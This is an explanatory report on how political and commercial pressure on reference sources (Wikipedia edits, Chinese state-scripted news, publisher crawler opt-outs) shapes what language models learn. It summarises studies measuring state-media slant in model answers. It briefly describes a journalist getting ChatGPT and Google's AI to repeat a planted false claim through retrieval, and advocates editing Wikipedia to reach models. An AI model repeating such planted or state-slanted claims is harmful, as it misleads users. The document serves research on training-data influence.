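# Political Pressure on the Reference Sources That AI Models Learn From

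## How reference text enters a language model and who can press on it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from text that other people wrote for other purposes. Some of it comes from reference corpora, which are encyclopedias, news archives, fact-check databases and similar collections that many developers trust as sources. The developers do not control these sources. Volunteers write Wikipedia, publishers own the news archives, and governments in many countries decide what the press may print. Upstream pressure means any attempt to change a reference corpus, its rules or its availability, whether or not the aim is to influence AI. Such pressure can change what AI models tell their users, but researchers have only begun to measure how often and by how much.

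### From an edit to an answer

Suppose that in April 2023 a volunteer adds one sourced sentence to the English Wikipedia article on a restaurant chain, to report that the chain missed its own deadline to stop using eggs from caged hens. Campaigners have made real edits much like this one. In late 2025, somebody asks a chatbot whether the chain treats animals well. The sentence can reach the chatbot's reply through pretraining or retrieval.

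In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs a very large collection of text through the model. At each point the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Training on the restaurant article leaves many small adjustments that make some continuations more likely than others, rather than a filed copy of the article.

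Developers train on a snapshot of Wikipedia, a copy of the encyclopedia as it stood on one date. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has offered such copies for download since at least 2003. The best public account of the later steps is *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US nonprofit that publishes its training data. Ai2 took a March 2023 snapshot of Wikipedia, removed the formatting and every page of 25 words or fewer, and mixed the rest with academic papers, code and web pages. The web pages, about three quarters of the mix, came from Common Crawl, a public archive that developers use to build many of their training sets. Ai2 filtered the web pages for spam, language and repetition, then removed duplicates, which cut them from 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

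Ai2 then trained the model on 100 billion tokens of selected text, in a much shorter stage it calls midtraining, and after that on long documents. Post-training followed, in which a developer shapes how the model answers and behaves by using example conversations, comparisons between better and worse replies, and rewards for good results. Ai2 had a model that would hold a conversation only after post-training.

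Retrieval skips all of this. While answering, the chatbot's software looks up web pages or documents and places passages from them next to the user's question. The model writes its reply with those passages in its input, but is not itself changed. If the search finds the restaurant article, the model can use the sentence about the hens, however long ago it finished training.

### How long a change takes to arrive and to disappear

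Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, as the programmer Simon Willison reported at the time. The invented sentence was added a month after the March 2023 snapshot, so it is absent from the model's encyclopedia text, even though the model came out 31 months after the edit. The sentence could still have entered the training data through Common Crawl, which Ai2 used up to the end of 2024, if a page in that archive carried the article or a copy of it. Other developers use more recent text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) documents the training data of Soofi S source by source. That German-English model was trained between March and May 2026 on a copy of Wikipedia from 2025.

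When a model retrieves pages through a search engine, an edit can reach it as soon as the engine picks up the new version, usually within hours or days for a busy site. Making such a change can also take little effort. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain described getting both companies' products to tell people that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist, which he said took him 20 minutes. The trick has to work through retrieval, since developers don't retrain models to pick up one reporter's joke.

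If another editor then deletes the sentence about the hens, a model that retrieves the article will no longer find it at the next lookup, though stale copies may remain on other sites. A model that learned the sentence in pretraining keeps whatever it learned until the developer replaces the model, and the replacement may learn it again because developers reuse old snapshots. The Wikipedia text in Olmo 3, for example, came from an earlier Ai2 collection that had also supplied the previous model, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Anything in an article when that snapshot was taken went into the data pool for both models, even if editors removed it an hour later.

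A model trained on a recent Wikipedia snapshot may still reflect older versions of the articles. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which month's wording each model predicted best. They used perplexity, a score that is lower when a model predicts a text better. RedPajama, a set of open models whose training data included a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023, matched the text of 2019 best. Old copies of the articles from years of Common Crawl outweighed the one recent copy, and the filters meant to remove duplicates had missed copies with small differences. FalconRW's training data excluded wikipedia.org altogether, but the model still clearly matched Wikipedia text from around January 2020 best, because the data included other sites that copied the encyclopedia.

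Ai2's later method partly addresses this problem by keeping only the page with the latest crawl date from each cluster of nearly identical web pages. The crawl date is when the page was collected, though, so a mirror site's copy of last year's article can have a later date than the corrected original.

### How much of the training text is Wikipedia

The most quoted figures come from two older papers, Brown and colleagues' account of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and Touvron and colleagues' account of Meta's LLaMA (2023). The table lists both models alongside three recent ones with published recipes. One of the recent models is Comma, which researchers trained only on public-domain and freely licensed text. Its figures come from Clayoquot and Bayer's *Wikipedia's political bias*, a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper.

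| Model | Year | What the figure covers | Share of pretraining text | Passes over that text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 |
| LLaMA | 2023 | Wikipedia in 20 languages | 4.5% | 2.45 |
| Comma | 2025 | Eight Wikimedia projects | 8.6% | 6 |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.7 |
| Soofi S | 2026 | English Wikipedia, first phase | 0.2% | 5 |

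The column of passes records upweighting, which means showing a model some sources more often than their size alone would give. If a source is small and everything else appears once, its share of the training text is about its share of the corpus times the number of repetitions. An encyclopedia that makes up 0.04% of a corpus and appears four times counts as about 0.16%. Real recipes repeat other sources too, so this figure has to be divided by the average number of passes over the whole corpus. In Soofi S, English Wikipedia made up 10 billion of 16.35 trillion tokens, or 0.06%. Five passes would have raised that to 0.3% if nothing else had been repeated, but the team also repeated much of the other text, which brought the total to 23.05 trillion tokens and Wikipedia's share to 0.2%.

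Giving Wikipedia extra weight in training data was once routine, and many writers still assume it happens. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026), a study of animal advocates on Wikipedia, states that the encyclopedia carries more weight than text from web crawls. Ai2 did the reverse for Olmo 3, repeating the best web pages up to seven times and using only about two thirds of its encyclopedic text, without repeating any. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small team's model whose training mix had no separate Wikipedia portion, so any Wikipedia text in it came from crawled pages or other collections. Wikipedia's share has fallen mainly because the rest of the data has grown. Roughly the same 3.7 billion tokens made up 0.1% of the OLMo 2 mix and 0.04% of the larger pool for Olmo 3. Comma is the exception because its makers ruled out most of the web. Clayoquot and Bayer found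 that a Wikimedia Foundation executive claimed in 2023 that Wikipedia was almost always the largest source in training sets, based on a study that put it at 0.19% of tokens.

The largest commercial developers do not publish such breakdowns for their current models, so the table does not establish what the most widely used chatbots learned from.

A count of Wikipedia pages also leaves out the text that other models have generated from them. Ai2 had a language model write reading-comprehension questions and answers from Wikipedia passages. These made up 3% of midtraining, or 3 billion tokens, compared with 2.5 billion tokens of encyclopedic text in all of pretraining. The Soofi S mix includes a synthetic collection of about 80 million texts generated from just 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles, an average of more than 1,300 per article. The English part of this collection had over twice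 the weight of English Wikipedia itself. An editor of one of those articles could have had far more reach than an editor of an article outside the collection, provided the edit survived the rewriting, which neither team tested.

An article's share of the text on its own subject probably matters more than its share of the total. For the question about the restaurant chain, that means the share of text about the chain and its eggs that comes from one article and its copies. This may be very little on a famous subject and nearly everything on an obscure one. Researchers call the second case a data void, where few reliable pages exist and whoever writes about the topic dominates. Whole languages can come close to this. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of all web data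 in Uyghur.

### What a source can change in a model

The simplest effect is on facts, such as whether the model can report that the chain missed its deadline. A second is on salience, the importance a topic seems to have. For example, the model might bring up hens when a user asks only for a general description of the chain. A third is on valence, which is how favourable or unfavourable an answer is towards its subject. Valence can shift while every stated fact stays correct, because a writer can make a company look bad by choosing which true things to include. The fourth is on general dispositions, which are traits that show across subjects, such as honesty or a readiness to help with harmful requests. A change in honesty would appear in conversations about tax or chemistry as much as in ones about restaurants.

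Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others, and the literature on upstream pressure does not always distinguish them. Brazilek and colleagues measured how much 125 Wikipedia edits helped small models predict text about animal welfare, though their subtitle promises to show how advocacy shapes the "values" of language models. The edits helped a good deal with that text. On questions about other aspects of the companies involved, such as how many stores they have, the edits ranked about where chance would put them. This is decent evidence that models pick up facts and associations from such edits, although the researchers say they did not test what a chatbot tells people in conversation. The study does not establish whether the edits affect valence. It also offers no direct evidence about general dispositions, and an effect so confined to its topic gives no reason to expect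 a change in them.

There is separate evidence on valence. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Waight, Yang and colleagues observe that the same political question can get very different answers in two languages, and they trace part of the difference to government control of the press. A model that describes a government more favorably in that government's own language may still get names and dates right, and it has not necessarily become more deferential or less truthful in general. Developers work on such traits mostly in post-training. How far post-training also removes a slant inherited from the model's sources is a separate, contested question.

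### The forms of pressure

People and institutions can press on a reference corpus in at least seven ways:

- Editing: the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose coalition of volunteers, added material on animal welfare to 115 Wikipedia articles.
- Changing the rules: a small group took over the running of the Croatian-language Wikipedia and decided what counted as acceptable content.
- Censoring: a government forbids the local press to print criticism of it.
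- Flooding: the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites, republishes news articles in enormous numbers.
- Legal threats: the Indian news agency ANI sued the Wikimedia Foundation over Wikipedia's article about the agency.
- Withdrawal: Common Crawl, over copyright concerns, removed New York Times articles from its recent collections and stopped gathering new ones.
- Building a rival source: an AI developer launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia of its own that competes with Wikipedia.

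These forms of pressure require very different resources. Anyone with a free account can edit Wikipedia, though other editors can change or revert the edits. Taking over a project's rules requires a determined group and some years, and censorship requires a state. Only the owner of a text, or at least of the site that hosts it, can withdraw it, and withdrawal works only as far as developers respect it. In the announcement that Willison quotes, Ai2 promises not to collect from sites that explicitly disallow it. A free licence already covers the past work of Wikipedia's volunteers, but Brent Hecht, a researcher at Microsoft, still urged them in a 2024 conference talk to consider a "data strike".

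Censoring and withdrawal are also harder to detect than edits or floods of articles, which leave text that an investigator can find and count. When a newspaper never prints a story, or an archive no longer holds it, the training set contains nothing to find, and the model learns from the text that remains.

Some people who put pressure on reference sources want to influence AI, but many do not. Brazilek and colleagues, who include a member of the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, recommend editing as a cheap way for advocates to reach language models, though the edits they studied may well have been meant at first to persuade human readers. Waight and colleagues write that governments which control their citizens' information "may also inadvertently" shape the training data in their country's language. Such governments censor to influence a domestic audience and would do so even if chatbots did not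 exist.

Training works the same way whatever the motive behind the text, but someone who sets out to influence models can watch the results and adjust, while unplanned influence is hard for anyone to steer. A developer who looks only for signs of a campaign against AI will miss unplanned influence, which may be larger. A single act can also have planned and unplanned effects. A publisher that blocks AI crawlers is thinking about AI, as well as payment and control over its work. If the news left for training then leans further towards state outlets, the publisher has helped cause a shift it never wanted.

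## Chinese state-coordinated news in training data

The best-documented case of a government affecting what language models learn involves the Chinese press. *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, May 2026), reports six studies. Five examine whether news that the Chinese government writes or selects gets into training data, and whether it makes models more favourable to that government. The sixth looks for a similar pattern in 37 other countries.

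The researchers call such news state-coordinated media, whoever publishes it. They avoid the word "propaganda" because people often use it just to discredit media they oppose. Their collection has two parts. About 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 follow scripts that the central government ordered both party and commercial newspapers to print. Some of the same researchers had estimated in an earlier project which of roughly 10 million articles were scripted. Another 199,000 articles come from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for teaching the political thought of Xi Jinping, China's leader. The technology company Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department.

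### Government wording in an open training set

OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose what their models train on, so the team began with CulturaX, an open collection of 6.3 trillion tokens derived from Common Crawl. Its Chinese part contains about 189 million documents.

To find government wording in it, the team split every document into overlapping five-word sequences and used cosine similarity to score how many sequences two documents shared. If no sequence repeats within a document, the score is the number of shared sequences divided by √(n × m), where n and m are the numbers of sequences in the two documents. Two articles of equal length that share a fifth of their sequences score 0.2, which the team set as the threshold for a match. Two research assistants then read a sample of pairs. One judged that 86% of the pairs just above the threshold involved copying, either from each other or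 from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

About 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched state-coordinated news. Pages about soccer or the weather matched at about that rate. For pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. These rates by subject probably matter more than the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues compare the 1.64% with the 0.04% of documents that come from Chinese Wikipedia's own web address, a ratio of 41 to 1. That ratio exaggerates the difference because the 1.64% includes copies of the government's text, while the 0.04% includes only Wikipedia's original pages. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as the government's, 0.13% of documents matched, and the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

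Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of the Xinhua news agency, the central government, a biotech company and a machine manufacturer, as well as a site for reading fiction. A developer who blocked every official Chinese domain would leave most of this text in place.

Most of the matched pages in CulturaX shared only passages with a script, not the whole article. The researchers think the most common cause is official phrasing that has spread across the Chinese internet. The 3.1 million is therefore a count of pages that contain government wording, and many of those pages may be about something else. The method also misses a lot, because the two collections cover only some of the ways the state directs the press. When the researchers instead used seven million Xinhua articles and the transcripts of the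 state broadcaster's evening news, match rates were higher, and again highest for political pages.

### Phrases that commercial models can complete

CulturaX is a stand-in for the data that commercial developers use. To find out what commercial models had been trained on, the team used memorisation probes, which give a model the start of a text and check whether it produces the rest. They selected 1,000 twenty-word sequences that best distinguished state-coordinated news from other Chinese web pages, and 1,000 that were typical of the other pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each sequence. They counted a sequence as memorised if the number of character changes needed to turn the model's continuation into the real one was less than 40% of the length.

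In January 2025, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated sequences, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary sequences. One sequence reproduced word for word was a party formula about the "Four Consciousnesses", the "Four Confidences" and the "Two Upholds". The team chose sequences that a model was likely to have memorised, so these rates do not measure how much state news the training data contained.

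To check whether the slogans were simply easy to guess, the team looked up how the same ten-word openings continued in a sample of CulturaX. They found only one continuation for 44% of the ordinary sequences, against 6% of the state-coordinated ones, so the slogans were if anything harder to guess. But the ordinary sequences are a slightly odd comparison. Many of the published examples are copyright notices and disclaimers that Chinese websites copy from one another, and developers may well filter out such boilerplate before training. If they do, it is not surprising that models complete slogans at least as often as ordinary sequences.

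In a harder test with longer passages, the team took three consecutive sentences at random from each of 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. Given the first half of a passage, the models closely reproduced the rest in 50 cases, which covered 37 different passages. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, accounted for 26 of them. One passage was Xi's message of condolence after the explosion in Beirut in August 2020. A model is unlikely to produce such a text without having seen it, so this is good evidence that scripted news was in the training data. It does not show slant, because a message of condolence could be in training data without doing harm.

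### Continued pretraining on scripted news

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team turned to continued pretraining, the further training of a finished model on added text. They chose Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), because it had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies of it on three kinds of Chinese text:

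- scripted news;
- other news from state-controlled papers, similar to the scripted articles in topic, year and length;
- general web pages from CulturaX, after removing any that overlapped with state-coordinated news.

Each copy then went through the same short post-training, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. The original model received the same post-training but no extra Chinese text. For each of 144 questions about China, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked whichever answer was more favourable to China, the copy's or the original's. A win rate of 50% would mean the copy was no more favourable to China than the original, and no less.

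After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the win rate was almost 80%. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so together they contained no more than 3.3 million tokens. Waight and colleagues found that scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state-controlled news and then general web text. The table shows how the four versions answered "Is China an autocracy?", which the team asked in Chinese, after 64,000 examples of each kind of text.

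| Extra training text | Answer, in translation |
|---|---|
| None | China is an autocratic country whose central government holds the power |
| General web pages | China is "an autocratic state", and the Communist Party leads its government |
| Other state-controlled news | China is "not an autocratic country"; its system is a hybrid that includes separation of party and government |
| Scripted news | China is "not an autocratic country"; its socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy" |

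The win rate measures how often an answer became more favourable, but not by how much, so examples like this one are needed to show the size of the change. The order in the first table is an average tendency that does not hold for every question, as another published example shows. Asked whether local elections in China are fair and just, the original model already said they were, "to a certain extent". The copy with general web pages called them fair without reservation and added, wrongly, that China has a multi-party electoral system. The copy with other state-controlled news was more critical than the copy with general web pages, and mentioned that candidates need the government's approval.

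The effect also appeared in other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, the same order as the number of tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. English answers also shifted, but less.

The team repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller Meta model, and got similar results. The scripted news had less effect when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese. Developers of commercial models presumably do some of their post-training in Chinese, which suggests that the experiment overstates the effect of the same text on their products.

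The proportion of government news was also unrealistic, as an anonymous referee for *Nature* objected. Commercial models are trained on government news mixed with neutral and hostile text, while this small model was given it nearly undiluted. Waight and colleagues replied that government wording makes up a large fraction of the political pages in CulturaX, that two of their three text collections contained no scripts, and that post-training came after the state news. They accepted the main point, that nobody outside a company can run a realistic version of the experiment, and added a warning to the paper that text used late in training affects models more strongly. The experiment establishes the direction of the effect and shows that government scripts have a stronger effect than other state-controlled news on similar topics, but it does not estimate the size of the effect in ChatGPT or Claude.

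### The same question in Chinese and in English

Models tend to draw most on text in the language of the question. If state-coordinated news has affected commercial models, their answers about China's government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The team registered a plan for this test in advance and asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, 70 questions about China. The questions included whether Xi is a dictator and whether China's legislature, the National People's Congress, is a "rubber stamp".

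The researchers then translated each pair of answers into a single language so that raters could not tell which answer was originally in Chinese. Nine research assistants, all fluent in Chinese, chose the more favourable answer in each pair. They picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to guessing, although most raters preferred the Chinese version on some of these questions and the English version on others.

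The team extended the comparison to more models by using a language model as the judge. On questions about China, the judge rated the Chinese answer as more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Each company's larger model showed the bigger gap, so extra capability had not removed it. For Russia and North Korea, the figures ranged from 53.5% to 77.8%. The team treats this as a spillover, and Chinese state media do defend other authoritarian governments as well as their own. The results barely changed when the team checked the judge against human ratings and corrected for its errors.

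DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company and directly subject to Chinese regulation, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions, in both languages. Whatever effect state-coordinated news had on GPT-4o, its answers were still far from DeepSeek-R1's.

The researchers had written the earlier questions themselves, and few users ask a chatbot to complete the sentence "my opinion on Xi Jinping is". They therefore took 822 real Chinese-language prompts about Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT's models. After a referee pointed out that these users may be unusual, the researchers added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. Every model they tested was again more favourable in Chinese.

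The team estimates that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat began with a prompt about Chinese politics. About half of those prompts asked for a piece of writing, often for school or work, and only 30% sought information or an opinion, such as "How do you evaluate Li Keqiang [a former premier]?" A slant in the requested writing may reach more people than one in the answers, because others read it, but the study did not look at what users did with the text.

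### Thirty-seven other countries

A Chinese result might reflect something peculiar to China or to the Chinese language, so the last study leaves China out and compares other countries, ranging from Norway and Japan to Vietnam and Turkmenistan. Each is home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so its media supply most of the news in that language. In early 2025 the team put 4,941 questions about these countries to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, each in English and in the national language. They compared the results with scores from the World Press Freedom Index, an annual ranking by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

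The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed little difference between the languages, and the OpenAI models tended to answer less favourably in the national language.

The result held in most of the checks. It held with Spanish instead of English as the comparison language, and with Chinese for every model except Claude 3 Sonnet. It also held with several other measures of media freedom. When the researchers asked the models about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared, which rules out the idea that models just answer more politely in certain languages. Questions about named leaders showed a much weaker pattern, perhaps because the Claude models avoid judging politicians.

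This is a correlation across 37 countries, and countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways. Their languages often have less text online, and developers may put less work into post-training for Tajik than for Swedish. Journalists in free countries also write more critically about their own governments, and the paper cites research that competition between media encourages negative news. Training on this harsher coverage could produce the same correlation even if no government had scripted any news.

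### How far the causal claim holds

Waight and colleagues write that no single study is decisive and that each has other possible explanations. They argue that state control of the media explains all six results better than any alternative does.

One possible explanation is that people who write in Chinese view China more favourably, on average, than people who write in English, whoever controls the press. The training experiment gives this some support, since general Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable. Scripted news shifted the model further, so the scripts have an effect of their own. But general web text from China also reflects state influence, because censors have already removed much of the criticism. The experiment therefore cannot separate ordinary patriotism from censorship. That would have required a fourth copy of the model, trained on Chinese-language journalism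 from somewhere with a free press, such as Taiwan.

In the 37-country audit, models were no more favourable about countries with a free press when answering in those countries' own languages than when answering in English. If people everywhere wrote warmly about their own country and models picked that up, Danish answers about Denmark, for example, should be more favourable than English ones. A general home-language effect therefore cannot be the full explanation.

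Uneven post-training may also explain part of the gap between languages. Developers may train models to give balanced answers about contested politics mainly in English, and that balance may carry over only partly to other languages. On this account, the favourable slant still comes from state-coordinated news, but post-training determines how much of it users see.

Comparing languages may also understate the effect. In the training experiment, scripted news moved the English answers as well, and the comparison cancels out any shift that both languages share.

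The *Nature* referee objected that the findings were predictable and that earlier papers had already found the language gap. Zhou and Zhang, for instance, had compared GPT's answers about American and Chinese politics in English and Chinese. Waight and colleagues replied that the gap could not be assumed, because a model uses much of the same internal machinery for every language and some effects of post-training carry over between languages. They said their contribution was to connect the gap to a specific source and measure it. That seems fair, since the earlier papers showed that answers differ by language, and the new work adds that government text is in the training data and pushes answers in the observed direction.

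There is strong evidence that training data contains Chinese state-coordinated news, and that enough of it makes a small model more favourable to China's government. This news has probably also contributed to the language gap in commercial models. Nobody outside the companies knows how much, since finding out would require training a commercial model without it.

Another limitation is the age of the models. The human raters judged answers from GPT-3.5 in November 2023, and the newest OpenAI model in the paper's main results, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. Waight and colleagues offer interactive pages and a replication on their project website. According to the *Nature* paper, the replication covers the memorisation probes, the Chinese and English comparison and the 37-country audit, and uses the newest models at the time of publication. The site's written summary still quotes the figures for the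 older models, and developers have released newer models since publication.

A narrower gap in later models would not prove that the influence has gone. A developer could close the gap by having the software translate every question into English before the model answers. The paper points out that this would remove a visible symptom but leave the training data unchanged.

### Text that loses its source

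When a chatbot repeats a party newspaper's claim in its own words, users cannot take the source into account as they could if they saw the newspaper's name above an article. Waight and colleagues describe this as laundering, because training "severs information and opinion from their source" and makes government text look objective.

If only 12% of the matched pages come from known government or news sites, then most of the state-coordinated wording had already lost its official label when Common Crawl collected it, before any model was involved. Training removes any labels that are left. A chatbot that looks up a page while answering, however, can at least name that page.

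Hendrix (2026) goes beyond the evidence in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* by telling readers to expect their chatbots to "parrot propaganda". The models completed at most about a tenth of the phrases that the researchers had chosen as easy to memorise, and the usual effect was a more favourable answer in one language than in another. None of the six studies tested whether people believe a claim more readily from a chatbot than from a state newspaper. The researchers say only that they fear this, and cite other research on how persuasive chatbots can be.

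### When an institution's text has most influence

Governments are not the only institutions that publish a great deal of uniform text. Waight and colleagues expect the influence of any institution on models to be strongest under three conditions:

- It produces a critical mass of a particular kind of content.
- It phrases its key ideas consistently, which makes them easy for a model to pick up.
- It writes in a language that is scarce in training data and that people speak mostly in one country.

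Chinese official news clearly meets the conditions on volume and phrasing. About 71% of the world's Chinese speakers live in mainland China, but Chinese is not a scarce language online. The paper's reasoning therefore implies that smaller languages are more exposed.

The conditions are a hypothesis, and the team tested part of it on a subject far from politics. Health ministries publish schedules for when children should get each vaccine, and these differ between countries. The team collected 1,128 such recommendations from 59 countries and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, in each country's main language, for the right age.

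The models mostly gave the American schedule. Even where a country's own advice was different, they gave the American age between 51% and 69% of the time. In those cases, they gave the local age more often when few people elsewhere spoke the country's language. The team estimates that GPT-4o gave the correct local age 8% of the time for a country with 60% of its language's speakers, and 16.8% of the time for a country with 98%. This supports the condition about language, but the effect may be small against a much larger body of text, since a parent who asked in a language spoken almost only in their country would still usually get the wrong age for that country.

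### An effect that nobody seems to have planned

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence on models has so far been indirect and unintentional. The dates support this view, since the scripted articles appeared between 2012 and 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. The text entered training sets because it was plentiful, repetitive and free to copy.

The paper raises concerns about what governments will do now that they know their media can influence models. A state can influence them by continuing to publish in volume and keeping its articles free to read, without hacking anything or deceiving a developer. This is easier for state-owned media because they do not depend on subscribers. Independent newspapers need subscription income, and many are putting their work behind paywalls or suing to keep it out of training data.

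## News archives after independent publishers opt out

A news archive's slant can change without anyone writing or editing an article. Suppose a crawler collects 100 pages of news, 60 from independent outlets and 40 from government-controlled ones. If the independent outlets then withdraw 90% of their pages, leaving 6, the government-controlled share rises from 40% to 87%. Something like this has probably happened in Common Crawl since late 2023, though it involves a much smaller part of the training text than the most quoted figure suggests.

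### How publishers keep crawlers out

A publisher usually opts out through robots.txt, a file on its website that tells automated crawlers which pages they may collect. Each crawler has a name, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot, so the publisher can block one and allow another. Crawlers can ignore the file, and some have. A paywall also keeps text from crawlers, and the publisher can still license the text to developers it chooses.

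*The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that the newspaper's publisher, Dow Jones, began in May 2026 to block every crawler not on an approved list. That list includes search engines and three crawlers from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth more than $250 million with News Corp, Dow Jones's parent company. A newspaper can therefore disappear from a public archive while one AI developer can still crawl it.

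Estimates of how many news sites block AI crawlers depend heavily on the sample. *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, a survey of top news sites by the marketing company BuzzStream, found that 79% blocked at least one training crawler and 71% blocked crawlers used for retrieval. The survey covered almost 100 sites in the UK and US, according to *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026). But *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a count of 509 sites by the press standards body IPTC, found that about half blocked no AI crawler, while a quarter blocked more than 20. Blocking also varies by country. The factsheet *How many news websites block AI crawlers* reports that 79% of the most widely used news sites in the United States blocked OpenAI at the end of 2023, compared with 20% in Mexico and Poland. Newspapers were more likely than broadcasters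 to block AI crawlers.

Opt-outs cause slant only if the sites that opt out differ from those that don't. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets for accuracy. In May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites disallowing CCBot rose from 4.8% in September 2023 to 32.8% in January 2024 and 48.3% in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, it was still only about 3%.

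The real gap in access is probably smaller. The researchers also requested each site's home page while posing as ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler. About a quarter of the sites in each group blocked the request, so many misinformation sites apparently block crawlers without disallowing them in robots.txt.

### Counting state media in Common Crawl

State media is a broad category that includes public broadcasters such as the BBC, and it is distinct from misinformation. The October 2026 study *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* measured how much state media output reaches training data. The researchers started from State Media Monitor, a database that classifies outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control. They had a language model suggest web addresses for each outlet's newspapers and stations, then checked them by hand, which left 1,183 addresses.

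The researchers extracted every page at those addresses from FineWeb, an open training collection made from Common Crawl. Its English data covers 2013 to mid-2025, and its data in other languages ends in mid-2024. After dropping countries and languages with very few pages, they had 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. Many articles appear in several crawls, so only 58 million are distinct. The researchers counted the repeats because they are in the training data too.

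State Media Monitor sorts outlets into seven levels of state control. The researchers labeled the top three levels "controlled" and the other four "independent". The top three cover state-run outlets and public or private ones that a government has captured. RT, Xinhua and Qatar-based Al Jazeera count as controlled, while the BBC and France 24 count as independent. The labels describe who controls an outlet, and the researchers don't judge whether its articles are true. Their method counts only pages on an outlet's own site, so it misses the copied government wording that Waight and colleagues found across the Chinese web.

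### The shifts of 2016 and 2024

Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in the first English crawl, from 2013, and 93% in the last, from mid-2025. Most of the rise came in two steps, and the researchers give a different explanation for each.

The first shift came in autumn 2016, when the controlled share jumped from 36% to 60% between two crawls about a month apart. Multiplying the study's percentages by the size of each crawl gives roughly 300,000 controlled pages before the jump and 700,000 after it, while independent pages stayed near 500,000. The researchers therefore attribute this shift to an increase in controlled content. State outlets are very unlikely to have doubled their output in a month, so Common Crawl more likely started collecting more of what they published.

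In the second step, most of the independent pages disappeared. The same calculation gives roughly 200,000 of them in a crawl from spring 2022 and about 21,000 in one from mid-2025. Controlled pages fell much less, from roughly 400,000 to 350,000, even though the whole crawl shrank by two-fifths. The researchers conclude that independent publishers had opted out.

They date this shift to late 2024, but their crawl-by-crawl figures show it starting earlier. The controlled share rose from about 70% at the end of 2023 to about 80% in spring 2024, then passed 90% in March 2025. The first rise came just as large numbers of reputable sites began to refuse CCBot, which supports the explanation. But the share of reputable sites refusing CCBot hardly changed in early 2025, when the second rise occurred.

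A few large outlets may account for it. Nearly two-thirds of the independent English pages in the collection come from Australia, Britain, Canada and Ireland, each of which has one dominant public broadcaster. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the BBC, the Guardian, Reuters and the Associated Press are on the list of site owners that have asked Common Crawl not to collect their pages. A single entry on the list, from a US trade association, covers more than 900 news sites. The researchers inferred the opt-outs from page counts, so this cause is likely but not proven.

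### What the 93% measures

The 93% is a share of state media pages, which are a tiny and shrinking part of the English web. The last two columns of the table show each group's share of all English pages in the crawl, calculated by multiplying the study's figures.

| Crawl | State media, share of all pages | Controlled, share of state media | Controlled, share of all pages | Independent, share of all pages |
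|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.36% | 39% | 0.14% | 0.22% |
| Early 2017 | 0.6% | 64% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Mid-2025 | 0.19% | 93% | 0.18% | 0.01% |

Controlled state media were only slightly more common in 2025 than in 2013, and less than half as common as in early 2017. Independent public media changed much more, falling to about one page in 10,000.

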